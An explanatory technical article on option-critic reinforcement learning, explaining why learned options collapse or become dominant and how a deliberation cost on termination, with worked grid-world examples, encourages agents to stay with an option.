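# Deliberation costs in option-critic learning: training agents to stay with an option

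## What is an option, and what does it mean to commit to one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the simplest setting, the program chooses a new action at every time step, such as moving one cell left. An option is a behaviour that lasts longer than one step. "Walk to the east door" is an option because the program picks it once and follows it for as many steps as the walk takes. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the definition of an option that the field still uses in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed in *The Option-Critic Architecture* how a program can learn its options from reward alone, including when to stop each one. It is harder to settle how long the program should stay with an option once it has started, and even stating that problem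 requires some formal definitions.

### States, reward and value

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (its position on a grid, say) and takes one primitive action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

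Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the same two rewards are worth 0.21 and 0.17, so the agent has a much stronger reason to hurry. The discounted sum of rewards is the return, and the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy.

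Actor-critic methods learn a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic, at the same time. The actor is a function with adjustable parameters. After each step, the agent corrects the critic by comparing its estimate for the previous state with the reward received plus the estimated value of the new state. The learning rule adjusts the actor's parameters to make an action more likely in the state where the agent took it if the action turned out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse.

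### The three parts of an option

An option has a set of states where it may start, an option policy that picks primitive actions while it runs, and a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in a given state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The option may start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops once the door is open.

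β can be any probability from 0 to 1. If it is 0.1 in every state, the option lasts ten steps on average. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) mentions a constant β as a substitute for a fixed time limit, which would require counting the option's steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says β is commonly a sigmoid, a smooth curve that turns any number into a probability, and lists fixed rules and learned durations among the alternatives.

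Primitive actions are also options under this definition. Each can start wherever the action is available and always stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose only among options, some lasting one step and others much longer.

Under call-and-return execution, the selector (which most papers call the policy over options) picks an option, and that option's policy takes control until β ends the option. The selector then picks again. Bacon and colleagues assume this arrangement. They also let every option start in every state, so option-critic doesn't need a starting set, and each option consists of two learned functions, its policy and its β. These functions and the selector make up the actor. The critic estimates the value of options and of the actions within them.

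### One episode in four rooms

The usual small test for options is a grid of four rooms, joined in a ring by four doorways. Sutton and colleagues used it in 1999, and *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) uses a version with 13 × 13 cells, of which 104 are free and the rest are wall. In the 1999 version, the agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions, with probability 1/9 each. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, which the agent collects on its next action after reaching the goal cell, and γ is 0.9. A cell k moves from the goal is therefore worth about 0.9^k, or somewhat less because of slips.

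Sutton and colleagues supplied eight ready-made options, two for each room. Each follows a shortest path to one of the room's two doorways. Its β is 0 inside the room and 1 outside it, including at the doorways.

Suppose the agent starts in the north-west room, three cells west of the door in the east wall, and the goal is the doorway between the north-east and south-east rooms. The selector picks the option "go to the east door". The first move to the right succeeds, but the second slips and takes the agent down one cell instead. Since β is 0 there, the option continues. Its policy prescribes an action for every cell of the room, so it steers the agent back up and then right twice. After the fifth move the agent is in the doorway, where β is 1, and the option stops.

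The selector now picks again. It can choose the north-east room's "Go to the south door" option, because that option's starting set includes the doorway that leads into the room. If it does, and none of the next seven moves slips, the agent reaches the goal after twelve moves and two choices in total.

An option is more than a recorded sequence of moves because its policy chooses each action based on the current state. This let the first option handle the slip without any help from the selector. Only the choice of door was fixed until the agent reached it.

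### What an option is worth

Two values describe the agent's position while an option runs. The option value Q(s,o) is the expected return from following option o from state s until it stops and leaving all later choices to the selector. The state value V(s) is the expected return from letting the selector choose right away. It is the average of the option values, weighted by the probability μ(o|s) that the selector picks each one:

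V(s) = Σ μ(o|s) Q(s,o)

The option advantage is the difference between them:

A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s)

If we ignore slips, the goal is 10 moves from the episode's starting cell through the east door and 18 through the south door. "Go to the east door" is therefore worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and "go to the south door" is worth 0.9^18, or about 0.15. If the selector picks east nine times in ten, V is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.33, so the advantage is +0.02 for east and −0.18 for south. If the selector always picked the best option, V would equal the highest option value, 0.35, and no option could have a positive advantage. The advantage would then be zero for east and −0.20 for south.

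The same numbers apply in the middle of an option. When an option's policy and β depend only on the current state, continuing the option is worth as much as starting it in that state. So if the selector has made its one-in-ten pick and the agent is already heading south when it crosses this cell, A = −0.18 means that continuing is worth 0.18 less than choosing again.

On arrival in a new state the option continues with probability 1 − β, which is worth Q, and stops with probability β, which is worth V. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, write this mixture as

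U(s,o) = Q(s,o) − β(s) A(s,o)

With β = 0.5, an agent that arrives in the cell heading south has an expected return of 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.24. The chance of stopping adds 0.09 to that return because the advantage of heading south is negative. If the agent were heading east, the same chance of stopping would reduce its expected return by 0.01.

### Stopping is not switching

A termination hands the choice back to the selector. A switch is a termination after which the selector picks a different option. The two come apart because nothing stops the selector from picking the old option again, and Bacon and colleagues build this into their formula for how the agent moves from one pair of state and option to the next. It follows from that formula that the probability of a switch on arrival in state s is

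β(s) × (1 − μ(o|s))

If the termination probability β is 0.5 and the selector would pick the current option nine times in ten, the agent terminates its option on half of its steps and switches to a different one on one step in twenty. An agent with a single option can terminate it at every step and never switch, so Liu and Jing leave the one-option case out of a table that compares termination rules.

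Papers often blur the distinction between terminating an option and switching to a different one. Harb and colleagues describe U as the utility of "continuing with the same option or switching to a better one", although the second branch also covers picking the same option again. The distinction matters when measuring persistence. An agent that stops and restarts "go to the east door" in every cell takes the same path as an agent that never stops the option. It terminates often but rarely switches. Unlike the other agent, though, it has to select an option in every cell and could select a different one each time.

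### Why have options at all?

In principle, an agent can do without options, because every MDP has an optimal policy that maps the current state directly to a primitive action. Options affect the world only through primitive actions, so an agent cannot use them to earn a return that it could not earn with primitive actions alone. Sutton and colleagues make this point in their founding paper, and Harb and colleagues repeat it. A restricted set of options can even prevent the agent from behaving optimally. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could never completely solve the task, because those options lead only to doorways.

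The argument for options is speed. Sutton and colleagues planned routes in the four rooms by value iteration, which starts with a rough guess at every state's value and improves the guesses in repeated sweeps over the grid. With primitive actions and the goal in a doorway, correct values spread by one cell per sweep, and most cells still had their initial value of zero after two sweeps. With the doorway options, values were accurate for every cell in the rooms next to the goal after one sweep and for the whole grid after two. When the goal was in the middle of a room, they combined the options with primitive actions. The values then spread cell by cell until they reached a doorway and room by room after that, and they were close to correct everywhere by the fourth sweep.

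Options also speed up learning by trial and error. In the same grid, agents with the doorway options reached the goal much sooner than agents without them, even in the first episode, before they had learned anything about where the goal was. The options improve exploration because an agent choosing randomly among doorways moves through the building, whereas random single steps mostly keep it near its starting point. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, the agents that had only doorway options did worst in the long run. Klissarov and colleagues also list reuse as a benefit. The doorway options don't depend on the goal, so they work just as well after it has moved.

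This evidence may not generalize, because the researchers designed these options by hand to fit the floor plan, and Sutton and colleagues themselves call the doorway goal a particularly favourable case. Klissarov and colleagues warn that when an agent has to find its own options, the search can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. The search is most likely to be worthwhile when the agent can use the same options across many tasks.

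### Commitment

In this literature, an agent commits to an option by continuing it without choosing again. Machado and colleagues use the word this way in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021), where an agent that takes an option commits to following the option's policy until its termination condition holds. The word describes which part of the system has control and does not imply a promise or any attachment to the option.

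Commitment produces the gain in exploration, since an agent that reconsidered its destination at random on every cell would dither again. But commitment also stops the agent from changing course partway through an option, even if new states make the option a poor one, and Klissarov and colleagues name this as a limitation of call-and-return execution. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured the resulting loss in a small grid where every step gives a reward of −1. A selector trained to run each behaviour to its end needed 12 steps on average. The same selector needed 11 when it could choose again at every step, and a selector trained for choosing at every step needed 8. They designed the grid to make these losses visible, so the sizes mean little outside it. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues had already contrasted "committing irrevocably"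 to an option with re-evaluating the commitment on each step. They proved that with fixed options an agent never does worse by leaving an option whenever Q(s,o) is below V(s).

A termination function β allows degrees of commitment to an option. In each state, the agent continues with its current option without choosing again with probability 1 − β. The hand-made doorway options have β = 0 throughout the room, so the agent is fully committed until it leaves the room. With β = 1 everywhere, the agent has no commitment, and an option is only a label that the selector reassigns at every step. Option-critic can learn any β between 0 and 1, but when it learns from reward alone, it tends to drift towards β = 1.

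## Why do learned options shrink to a single step?

Option-critic learns β, like everything else, from the return on the task. Bacon and colleagues designed it so that a person has to specify only the number of options. Most earlier methods first looked for useful places to reach, such as doorways, and then trained an option to reach each one, which at worst took as much data and computation as solving the whole task. An option-critic agent instead raises β in a state if stopping there seems to improve the return, and lowers it if continuing seems better, without any doorway being marked as a place to stop.

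Option-critic worked in its first test. After 1,000 episodes in the four rooms, the goal moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic agents recovered faster than two kinds of agent without options. The problem with β appears with longer training, and the update rule causes it.

### One learning step

The critic estimates the option value Q(s,o) and also a finer value, Q_U(s,o,a), which is the expected return from taking primitive action a in state s while option o is running. The two fit together as follows:

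Q(s,o) = Σ_a π(a|s,o) Q_U(s,o,a)

Q_U(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) U(s′,o)

Here π is the option policy, r is the reward, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. U is the value of arriving in s′, accounting for the chance that the option stops there.

Suppose an option is running and its policy picks a move to the right. The agent observes the reward and the new cell, then adjusts Q_U for that move towards the reward plus γ times the value on arrival. Next it updates the option policy, making the move more likely by an amount that grows with Q_U. Bacon and colleagues used Q_U − Q instead in their Atari experiments, so that a move becomes more likely only if it beats the option's average, and this improved the agents substantially. The agent then adjusts β for the new cell and stops the option with probability β. If the option stops, the selector usually picks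 the option with the highest estimated value, but occasionally picks at random to keep the agent exploring.

In the tabular version, which stores separate numbers for each state and option, these changes apply only to the running option. The other options keep their old values, policies and β until the selector picks them.

Klissarov and colleagues say the option-policy update strictly generalizes the usual update for a policy without options, because the only difference is that an action's value depends on the running option. Their outline of the algorithm lists no option-specific objectives, so an option gets no credit for reaching a place of its own or for lasting a certain time.

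### The termination gradient

Substituting the value on arrival into the two equations above gives the intra-option Bellman equation, which Harb and colleagues write in terms of the option advantage:

Q(s,o) = Σ_a π(a|s,o) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) ( Q(s′,o) − β(s′,o) A(s′,o) ) ]

β now carries the option's name too, because each option has its own. Let ϑ stand for the adjustable parameters of the termination functions, and let ∂ stand for the derivative with respect to ϑ, which is how much a quantity changes per small change in ϑ. The rewards, the option policies and the environment do not depend on ϑ. Only the value on arrival does, and its derivative is

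∂U(s′,o) = −∂β(s′,o) A(s′,o) + (1 − β(s′,o)) ∂Q(s′,o) + β(s′,o) ∂V(s′)

The term with A covers the decision at s′ itself. If β goes up slightly, the agent exchanges Q for V slightly more often, and each exchange gains V − Q, which is −A. The other two terms cover later decisions, after the option has continued (with probability 1 − β) or after the selector has chosen again (with probability β). Each of these leads to another arrival, with another −∂β A of its own. The equation therefore has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation in which −∂β A takes the place of the reward. A value is the discounted sum of later rewards, and in the same way the full derivative is the discounted sum of these terms:

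∂J = −Σ d(s′,o) ∂β(s′,o) A(s′,o)

J is the expected return, and d(s′,o) is a weight for how often the agent arrives in s′ with option o running, with later arrivals discounted by γ. This is the termination gradient. The agent never computes the sum, because it meets each pair of state and option about as often as d requires. It makes one small change on each arrival:

ϑ ← ϑ − α ∂β(s′,o) A(s′,o)

where α is the learning rate. Strictly, later arrivals should count for less. Bacon and colleagues leave out that correction because it would take too many samples, and the uncorrected version performed well in their experiments.

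A negative advantage raises β and a positive one lowers it. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that if the current option is worth more than a newly selected one would be on average, its termination probability falls and the option lasts longer. The factor ∂β determines how fast β changes. When β is a sigmoid with one parameter per state and option, ∂β equals β(1 − β), which is largest at β = 0.5 and almost zero near 0 and 1. Bacon and colleagues set all parameters to zero at the start of the four-rooms task, so every β began at 0.5.

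The update is a gradual version of the 1999 rule of leaving an option whenever Q is below V. Raising β where A is negative is therefore sound for maximizing return, provided the estimates are right.

### Why the updates lean towards stopping

Bacon and colleagues saw options shrink in their Atari experiments and said this was expected, because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the same reason for predicting that options trained for return will "tend to disappear". If primitive actions are enough, an agent can stop its option at every step without losing return. This doesn't explain why training would increase the termination probability β, since an option with an optimal policy could run for the whole episode and earn the same return.

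The sign of the advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers β. A greedy selector always picks the option with the highest value, so no option can have a positive advantage, as in the four-rooms example. Liu and Jing define the advantage for this case and point out that the update can then only raise β.

The best option's termination probability, β, doesn't change, because its advantage is zero. But which option is best depends on the current value estimates, which keep changing during training. If an option drops to second place for a few visits to a state, its β there rises and stays higher after the option returns to first place. Over a long run, most options will probably fall behind another at some point in most states, and nothing lowers β afterwards.

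Exploration weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9.6 in some state, and the selector picks the better one 90% of the time and otherwise chooses between the two at random. It then picks the better option 95% of the time, so V is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9.6 = 9.98.

| Selector and estimates | V | A of the better option | A of the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
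| Greedy, correct estimates | 10 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Explores 10%, correct estimates | 9.98 | +0.02 | −0.38 |
| Explores 10%, the two estimates swapped | 9.98 | −0.38 | +0.02 |

With correct estimates, the exploring agent would sensibly learn to lower β for the better option and raise it for the worse one, but the increase would be much faster than the decrease. At the learning rate of 0.25 that Liu and Jing give for the original four-rooms agent, one update raises β for the worse option from 0.5 to about 0.506, while one update for the better option lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4997.

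A positive advantage this small is easy to lose. If the agent estimates V separately from the option values, an error just above 0.02, or 0.2% of the option's value, is enough to make the advantage negative. If it computes V from the same option values, the advantage turns negative only when the estimates rank the two options in the wrong order, which takes a combined error of more than 0.4. But the effect is then much larger. If the two estimates are exactly swapped, the better option's advantage drops to −0.38, and one such update cancels about nineteen correct ones. The better option's β will therefore tend to rise if the estimates are in the wrong order on more than one visit in twenty.

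In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) attribute the collapse partly to noisy value estimates. Under the usual training objective, an option should stop if another has a higher value, but during learning another option will often look better when it isn't. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) adds that stopping by mistake can also lead the agent to a worse option, because the selector then chooses again.

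Harutyunyan and colleagues say the collapse happens in the later stages of training. This may be because options become harder to tell apart as β rises. In the four-rooms episode, going all the way to the wrong door was worth 0.15, and going to the right one was worth 0.35. If the wrong option stops after one step, the agent loses only that step and the step back, so the option is worth 0.9^12, or 0.28. This shrinks the gap from 0.20 to 0.07, so a much smaller error in the estimates can reverse their order. Frequent stopping therefore makes reversals more likely, which raises β further.

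Before that happens, β can learn useful structure. In Bacon and colleagues' four-rooms agents with four and eight options, terminations were more likely near the doorways, although the researchers had built in no knowledge of them. For the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues limited the shrinking by adding 0.01 to the advantage, an early form of the deliberation cost. Harb and colleagues later trained Atari agents without any such term, and their options ended up terminating at every step.

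### What an agent loses when its options collapse

An agent whose options stop at every step loses the help with exploration that long options give, and its behaviour becomes harder to interpret. Bacon and colleagues trained an agent with two options in the Atari game Seaquest and found that one specialized in sequences with the up button and the other in sequences with the down button, so an observer could follow the agent's course from the active option alone. Harb and colleagues argue more generally that a long option compresses a stretch of behaviour into one identifier, which is easier to communicate than the details. This benefit is lost if the option can change at every step.

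They also expect long options to save computation. In their account, following an option takes little computation, but choosing one can take a lot, for instance when it requires predicting each option's outcome with a deep network or a simulator. An agent whose options last ten steps makes a tenth as many choices as one whose options last a single step. The saving is probably small in their own Atari agents, because a single network with shared layers produces the option values, action probabilities and termination probabilities.

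Options can collapse to a single step without lowering return. Liu and Jing prove that a termination rule trained on return either adds nothing or does harm. They also forced agents to terminate at every step in a version of the four rooms where each move carries a penalty of 1, and performance hardly changed at any number of options they tried. A designer who watches only the score could therefore miss the collapse, and would have to track how often options terminate to notice it.

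### The dominant option

Options can also fail by growing too long. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, show two paths taken by option-critic agents. On the healthy path, the agent uses three options. On the other, a single option covers the whole task without terminating. They consider this equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent follows one policy throughout, and they say the same of options that last one action. They attribute both failures to poorly chosen hyperparameters. Their own agents used the 0.01 term because options tended to terminate too often without it.

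In *Attention Option-Critic*, Chunduru and Precup report that an option-critic agent with four options in the four-rooms environment used one option 88.12% of the time, a second 11.88% of the time, and the other two never. They chose this single agent as an example of degenerate options. The percentages don't show how often the options terminated. An agent that terminates its option at every step and picks the same one again would produce the same figures, so one option can dominate in use even when β is close to 1. Johnson and Weitzenfeld's runaway option is different because it never terminates.

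The same update rule can either shrink options to a single step or let one option take over the task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* traces dominance to the termination function, which favours only the best option in a state and suppresses others that might do nearly as well, so only the option that currently looks best gets updated and it eventually dominates the whole task. In the two-option example, the leading option's advantage is 5% of its lead, so a lead of 0.4 gives +0.02 and a lead of 4 gives +0.20. Once the lead is large compared with the errors in the estimates, the updates steadily lower the leader's β and it runs for longer. If the options stay close in value, the errors determine which one looks best, and β rises for all of them. Adding a constant to every advantage holds off the collapse to single steps, but it can also help a leading option take over.

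Degenerate options may also make it harder to adapt. Chunduru and Precup trained agents in the four rooms for 30,000 episodes, then blocked one of the doorways and froze all of the network except its output layers. In several runs, option-critic failed to adapt at all. Chunduru and Precup suggest, without testing it separately, that the options had already degenerated before the change. The agent would then have to relearn its entire policy, when it might otherwise have had to change only one option.

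## How does a deliberation cost change the decision to stop?

Without a deliberation cost, an agent can learn to leave an option because its value is slightly lower than that of choosing again, or because of an error in the agent's estimates. A deliberation cost penalizes each termination by η, so the agent learns to stop only where the gain from choosing again exceeds η. Harb and colleagues derived this penalty from an argument about limited computation. It requires only a small change to the algorithm, in which the agent adds η to the option advantage before updating β.

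### Why choosing should cost something

The argument starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that a theory of good decisions should account for the decision-maker's limited time and computing power. The usual theory of MDPs leaves out those limits and ranks policies by return alone, and by that measure options add nothing. Harb and colleagues instead propose that good options are those that let an agent learn and plan faster.

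In their cost model, choosing an option costs η, and following it until it stops is either free or costs the same at every step. They compare this with models of the brain's prefrontal areas in which choosing among options is slow planning and behaviour within an option is fast habit. For the model to make sense, deciding whether to stop must also take little computation. Option-critic meets this condition because the agent only has to compute β for the running option. The 1999 rule, which is to leave an option whenever Q is below V, requires the agent to evaluate the alternatives each time it checks.

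Klissarov and colleagues describe limiting deliberation in another way, by checking for a better option only once every few steps. An agent that checks at every step can always change course, while an interval as long as the option gives call-and-return execution. But a fixed interval doesn't depend on what happens between checks, and the agent has to keep track of how many steps remain until the next one. With a deliberation cost, the agent can still stop in any state, but it needs a larger gain to justify stopping.

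Harb and colleagues chose η to suit the general scale of the values in their games, rather than timing any computation and converting that time into points. The argument from computation therefore explains why there should be a penalty for terminating, but it doesn't determine the size of the penalty.

### From a budget to a price

Let D(s,o) be the expected discounted sum of deliberation costs after the agent starts option o in state s, just as Q(s,o) is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Harb and colleagues first state the problem with a budget k:

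maximize Q, subject to D ≤ k

Both quantities are averages over the states and options in which an episode may start. Solving this problem directly generally takes linear programming, which is expensive and doesn't fit agents that learn from experience without a model of their environment. Harb and colleagues therefore use the Lagrangian form of the problem, which replaces the limit with a price:

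J = Q − ηD

η is the amount of return that the agent should be willing to give up to avoid one unit of cost. In a full solution of the budget problem, one would adjust η until D met the budget. Harb and colleagues fix η in advance, so k drops out and nothing guarantees that the agent stays within any particular budget. With η = 0, the problem is the original one of maximizing return.

The next step is to define the cost. Harb and colleagues charge the agent for terminating, and since β is the probability of a termination, the expected cost on arriving in s′ is

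c(s′,o) = γβ(s′,o)

They include γ for mathematical convenience. It lets the charge share the discount on the value of the next state.

The deliberation cost is also called a switching cost, but it applies to every termination, even if the selector picks the same option again. An agent that stops and restarts "go to the east door" in every cell therefore incurs the cost in every cell. This fits the reason for the cost, since choosing takes computation whichever option the agent picks.

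Harb, Bacon and Precup, in *Asynchronous Advantage Option-Critic with Deliberation Cost*, a shorter paper on the same method, show most directly how the charge enters the update. The agent continues with probability 1 − β and receives Q, or stops with probability β and receives V minus the charge. The value on arrival is therefore

U(s′,o) = (1 − β)Q + β(V − η) = Q − β(A + η)

where all the terms on the right refer to s′. The only difference from the earlier formula for U is that A + η has replaced A. The termination gradient comes from differentiating U, so the same replacement appears in the update:

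ϑ ← ϑ − α ∂β(s′,o) (A(s′,o) + η)

β now rises only where A is below −η.

### The margin in the two-option example

In the earlier example, two options were worth 10 and 9.6 in some state, and the selector picked the better one 95% of the time, so V was 9.98. Suppose that these values count task reward only. The charge then has the following effect:

| η | A + η, better option | A + η, worse option | What happens to β of the worse option |
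|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.02 | −0.38 | rises |
| 0.02 | +0.04 | −0.36 | rises |
| 0.5 | +0.52 | +0.12 | falls |

The agent still learns to leave the worse option at η = 0.02, but at η = 0.5 it learns to stay with that option. With the learning rate of 0.25 used earlier, one update at η = 0.5 lowers β from 0.5 to about 0.498 for the worse option and to about 0.492 for the better one, a drop about four times as large.

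Even a small deliberation cost η helps protect the better option against estimation errors. Suppose the agent's estimates of the two options are sometimes exactly swapped. With no deliberation cost, the better option's β tends to rise once this happens on more than one visit in twenty. At η = 0.02 the limit is one in ten, and at η = 0.18 it is one in two. Above η = 0.38, even swapped estimates don't raise β. A small η can therefore slow the collapse without making the agent keep options that are clearly worse.

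The deliberation cost η matters even more if the selector is greedy, because without it the termination probability β could never fall. With any η above zero, the advantage A plus η is positive for the option that currently looks best, so its β falls. If that option loses its lead for a few visits and its β rises, the increase is no longer permanent, because β can fall again once the option regains the lead.

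*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* describes η as the margin by which another option must be better than the current one before the agent should switch. Harb and colleagues suggest such a margin could correct for approximation errors or reflect uncertainty in the value estimates. Bacon's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Representation Learning* (2018), lists these reasons alongside computational and metabolic limits.

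If η allows for error in the estimates, it should shrink as they improve. If it accounts for the computation needed to choose an option, it should stay the same as long as choosing takes the same effort. A constant η therefore suits the computational reason better, although estimation error is closer to the cause of the collapse. In either case, the agent tolerates shortfalls of up to η.

### Spreading the cost over an option's length

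A long option pays for its choice once and then runs for many steps. Harb and colleagues work out the saving for an option that continues with the same probability κ in every state. The first step is certain. The second happens with probability κ and has weight γ, the third happens with probability κ² and has weight γ², and so on. The sum of these terms is the expected discounted duration:

d = 1/(1 − γκ)

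One charge of η spread over this duration gives a cost per step of

η/d = (1 − γκ)η

With κ = 0, the option lasts one step and the deliberation cost is η per step. With κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the option's discounted duration is about 9.2 steps and the cost is 0.109η per step. The table adds two other values of κ and gives the cost per step for η = 0.02.

| κ | Average length in steps | Discounted duration | Cost per step | Cost per step if η = 0.02 |
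|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | η | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.505η | 0.0101 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.109η | 0.0022 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 0.020η | 0.0004 |

Bacon calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it slightly overestimates the cost the agents actually incur. It assigns (1 − γ)η per step even to an option that never stops, which would incur no cost. The switching cost γβ averages γ(1 − κ)η per step, or 0.099η for κ = 0.9.

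Most of the saving comes from the first few steps of extra length. Going from one step to ten saves 0.89η per step, and going from ten to a hundred saves only another 0.09η. But the termination update doesn't weaken in the same way, because the agent adds the same η to the advantage of every option, long or short. The charge itself never favours stopping sooner, however long the option gets, so if longer options begin to hurt performance, only the task reward can make the agent stop them.

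### How far ahead the agent counts the cost

Harb and colleagues let the costs have their own discount factor, λ (Bacon's thesis writes τ):

J = Q − ηD, with rewards discounted by γ and costs by λ

η sets the size of each charge, and λ sets how much later charges count. Their experiments cover λ = 0 and λ = γ.

With λ = 0, only the charge on the next arrival counts. The critic learns the value of task reward alone, and the agent adds η only when it updates β. The algorithm adds η on every arrival, as if the calculation began again at each step, although the formula for J, taken literally, would cover only the first arrival after the start of an episode. The selector and the option policies still learn from task reward. The charge affects them only indirectly, because an option's value depends on when it stops.

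With λ = γ, the agent also subtracts η from the reward whenever an option stops. The critic's estimates then include all later deductions, which affects everything that learns from the critic. Suppose one option has an expected task return of 10 but leads to three later terminations, while another has an expected task return of 9.98 and leads to one. At η = 0.02, and ignoring discounting, their values after deductions are 9.94 and 9.96, so the selector learns to pick the second. Option policies likewise learn to prefer actions that lead to states where the option is likely to continue. The agent may therefore give up some task return to avoid later terminations, even when it isn't deciding whether to stop.

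The two settings can also lead to opposite decisions about stopping. The shorter paper by Harb and colleagues describes an agent whose option is slightly worse than the alternative now and will be much worse one step later, when the agent will have to stop it. Suppose that η is 0.5 and that staying for the extra step would lose 0.4 of task return. With λ = 0, the agent calculates −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1 and learns to continue. But it will pay the charge on the next step anyway. Continuing costs 0.4 plus a later charge of 0.5, while stopping now costs only the 0.5. With λ = γ, the later charge is part of the option's value, so A is −0.9 and A + η is −0.4. The agent learns to stop. (Discounting changes these figures slightly, since delaying a charge of 0.5 by one step saves 0.005 when γ is 0.99.)

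With λ = γ, then, η acts as a full margin only if continuing avoids a termination rather than delaying it. The charge can even be a reason to stop. Suppose two options would earn the same task return from here on, but the running one leads to three more terminations and the other to one. Stopping now adds one charge but avoids two later ones, so stopping is better. With λ = 0, the agent would continue because it ignores the later charges. Harb and colleagues describe this as a lack of foresight at small values of λ.

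The prediction problem is easier with λ = 0. As λ approaches 1, the agent has to predict its own terminations further into the future, and Harb and colleagues recommend choosing λ to suit what the system can represent. They tested λ = 0, where the critic needs no estimate of costs, and λ = γ, where a single estimate covers rewards and costs together. Any other value would require a separate estimate of D, because rewards and costs would have different discounts.

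### Earlier versions of the margin

Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor added a margin to the advantage before Harb and colleagues did, in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)* (2014). They worked on planning, where the agent knows how the environment works and a person supplies the options. They applied the 1999 stopping rule repeatedly, recalculating the values as the options changed, and this made the options shorter and shorter.

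One of their test problems was a grid of city blocks with four bus routes, which ran north, south, east and west without stopping. No combination of these routes could take a passenger to a new shopping centre. Ending a route early amounted to adding a bus stop, and the planner could then find a way there. But the plain rule can add a large number of stops, and a real city has a limited budget for them. Mann and colleagues therefore let an option end early only if

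Q(s,o) < V(s) − ρ(t)

where ρ(t) is a penalty that may depend on how long the option has been running. Moving V to the other side gives A + ρ(t) < 0, which is the condition for β to rise in option-critic, with ρ(t) in place of η. In one comparison, a constant ρ of 0.05 produced fewer stops than no penalty, and the route from start to goal was still optimal.

Stronger penalties produced longer options but worse solutions in Mann and colleagues' other problem, in which a shopkeeper decides when to restock a warehouse. Every order has a fixed cost, so frequent small orders are wasteful, but running out of stock is also expensive. The two options were to refill the warehouse and to order nothing, and neither stopped by itself. Mann and colleagues also proved that repeated interruption without a penalty finds the best set of options obtainable by cutting the original ones short, but with a penalty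 they could guarantee only a local optimum. They also had to drop the penalty wherever an option had already stopped in the previous round, because otherwise the method could alternate forever between two sets of options.

*Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* (2017) likewise describes the time penalty as a way to keep options from becoming too short.

The other forerunner is the 0.01 that Bacon and colleagues added to the advantage in their Atari agents. They described it as a margin between an option's value and the best value available, which makes options close to the best last longer. In some experiments, they also subtracted a penalty from the reward at each switch. The original option-critic paper therefore contained a version of both settings of λ. In their shorter paper, Harb and colleagues note that their update closely matches the earlier one, and they credit a 2015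 workshop paper by Bacon and Precup with introducing deliberation costs for options.

Harb and colleagues show that the constant in option-critic and the penalty in TRIO both correspond to λ = 0. Their main contribution was to derive the update from a stated objective, which clarifies what the constant is supposed to measure and what an agent ignores if it only adds η to the advantage.

### A charge for stopping or a bonus for continuing

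A designer could also give the agent a bonus of η for each step on which it continues an option, instead of a penalty of η for each termination. The two schemes are equivalent for some purposes. When the option stops, the penalty scheme adds −η to the reward and the bonus scheme adds 0. When the option continues, the penalty scheme adds 0 and the bonus scheme adds η. The reward is therefore η higher on every step under the bonus scheme.

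If every episode has the same number of steps, this difference adds the same total to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best. But if the agent can influence an episode's length, the bonus rewards it for prolonging the episode. Suppose that reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.02. An agent that wanders forever without stopping its option earns nothing under the charge, but under the bonus it collects a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the reward for stepping into the goal.

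The charge can distort behaviour in the other direction by making a quick failure more attractive, since ending the episode early also ends the charges for an agent whose options keep stopping. The agent can reduce this incentive by stopping its options less often, and it is never charged if it never stops one. The incentive created by the bonus, however, is strongest for an agent that never stops an option.

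With λ = 0, a charge for terminating an option and a bonus for continuing it have the same effect. The expected charge on arrival is ηβ and the expected bonus is η(1 − β), so each contributes −η∂β to the termination gradient. The designer has to choose between them only if they enter the critic.

### The A2OC algorithm

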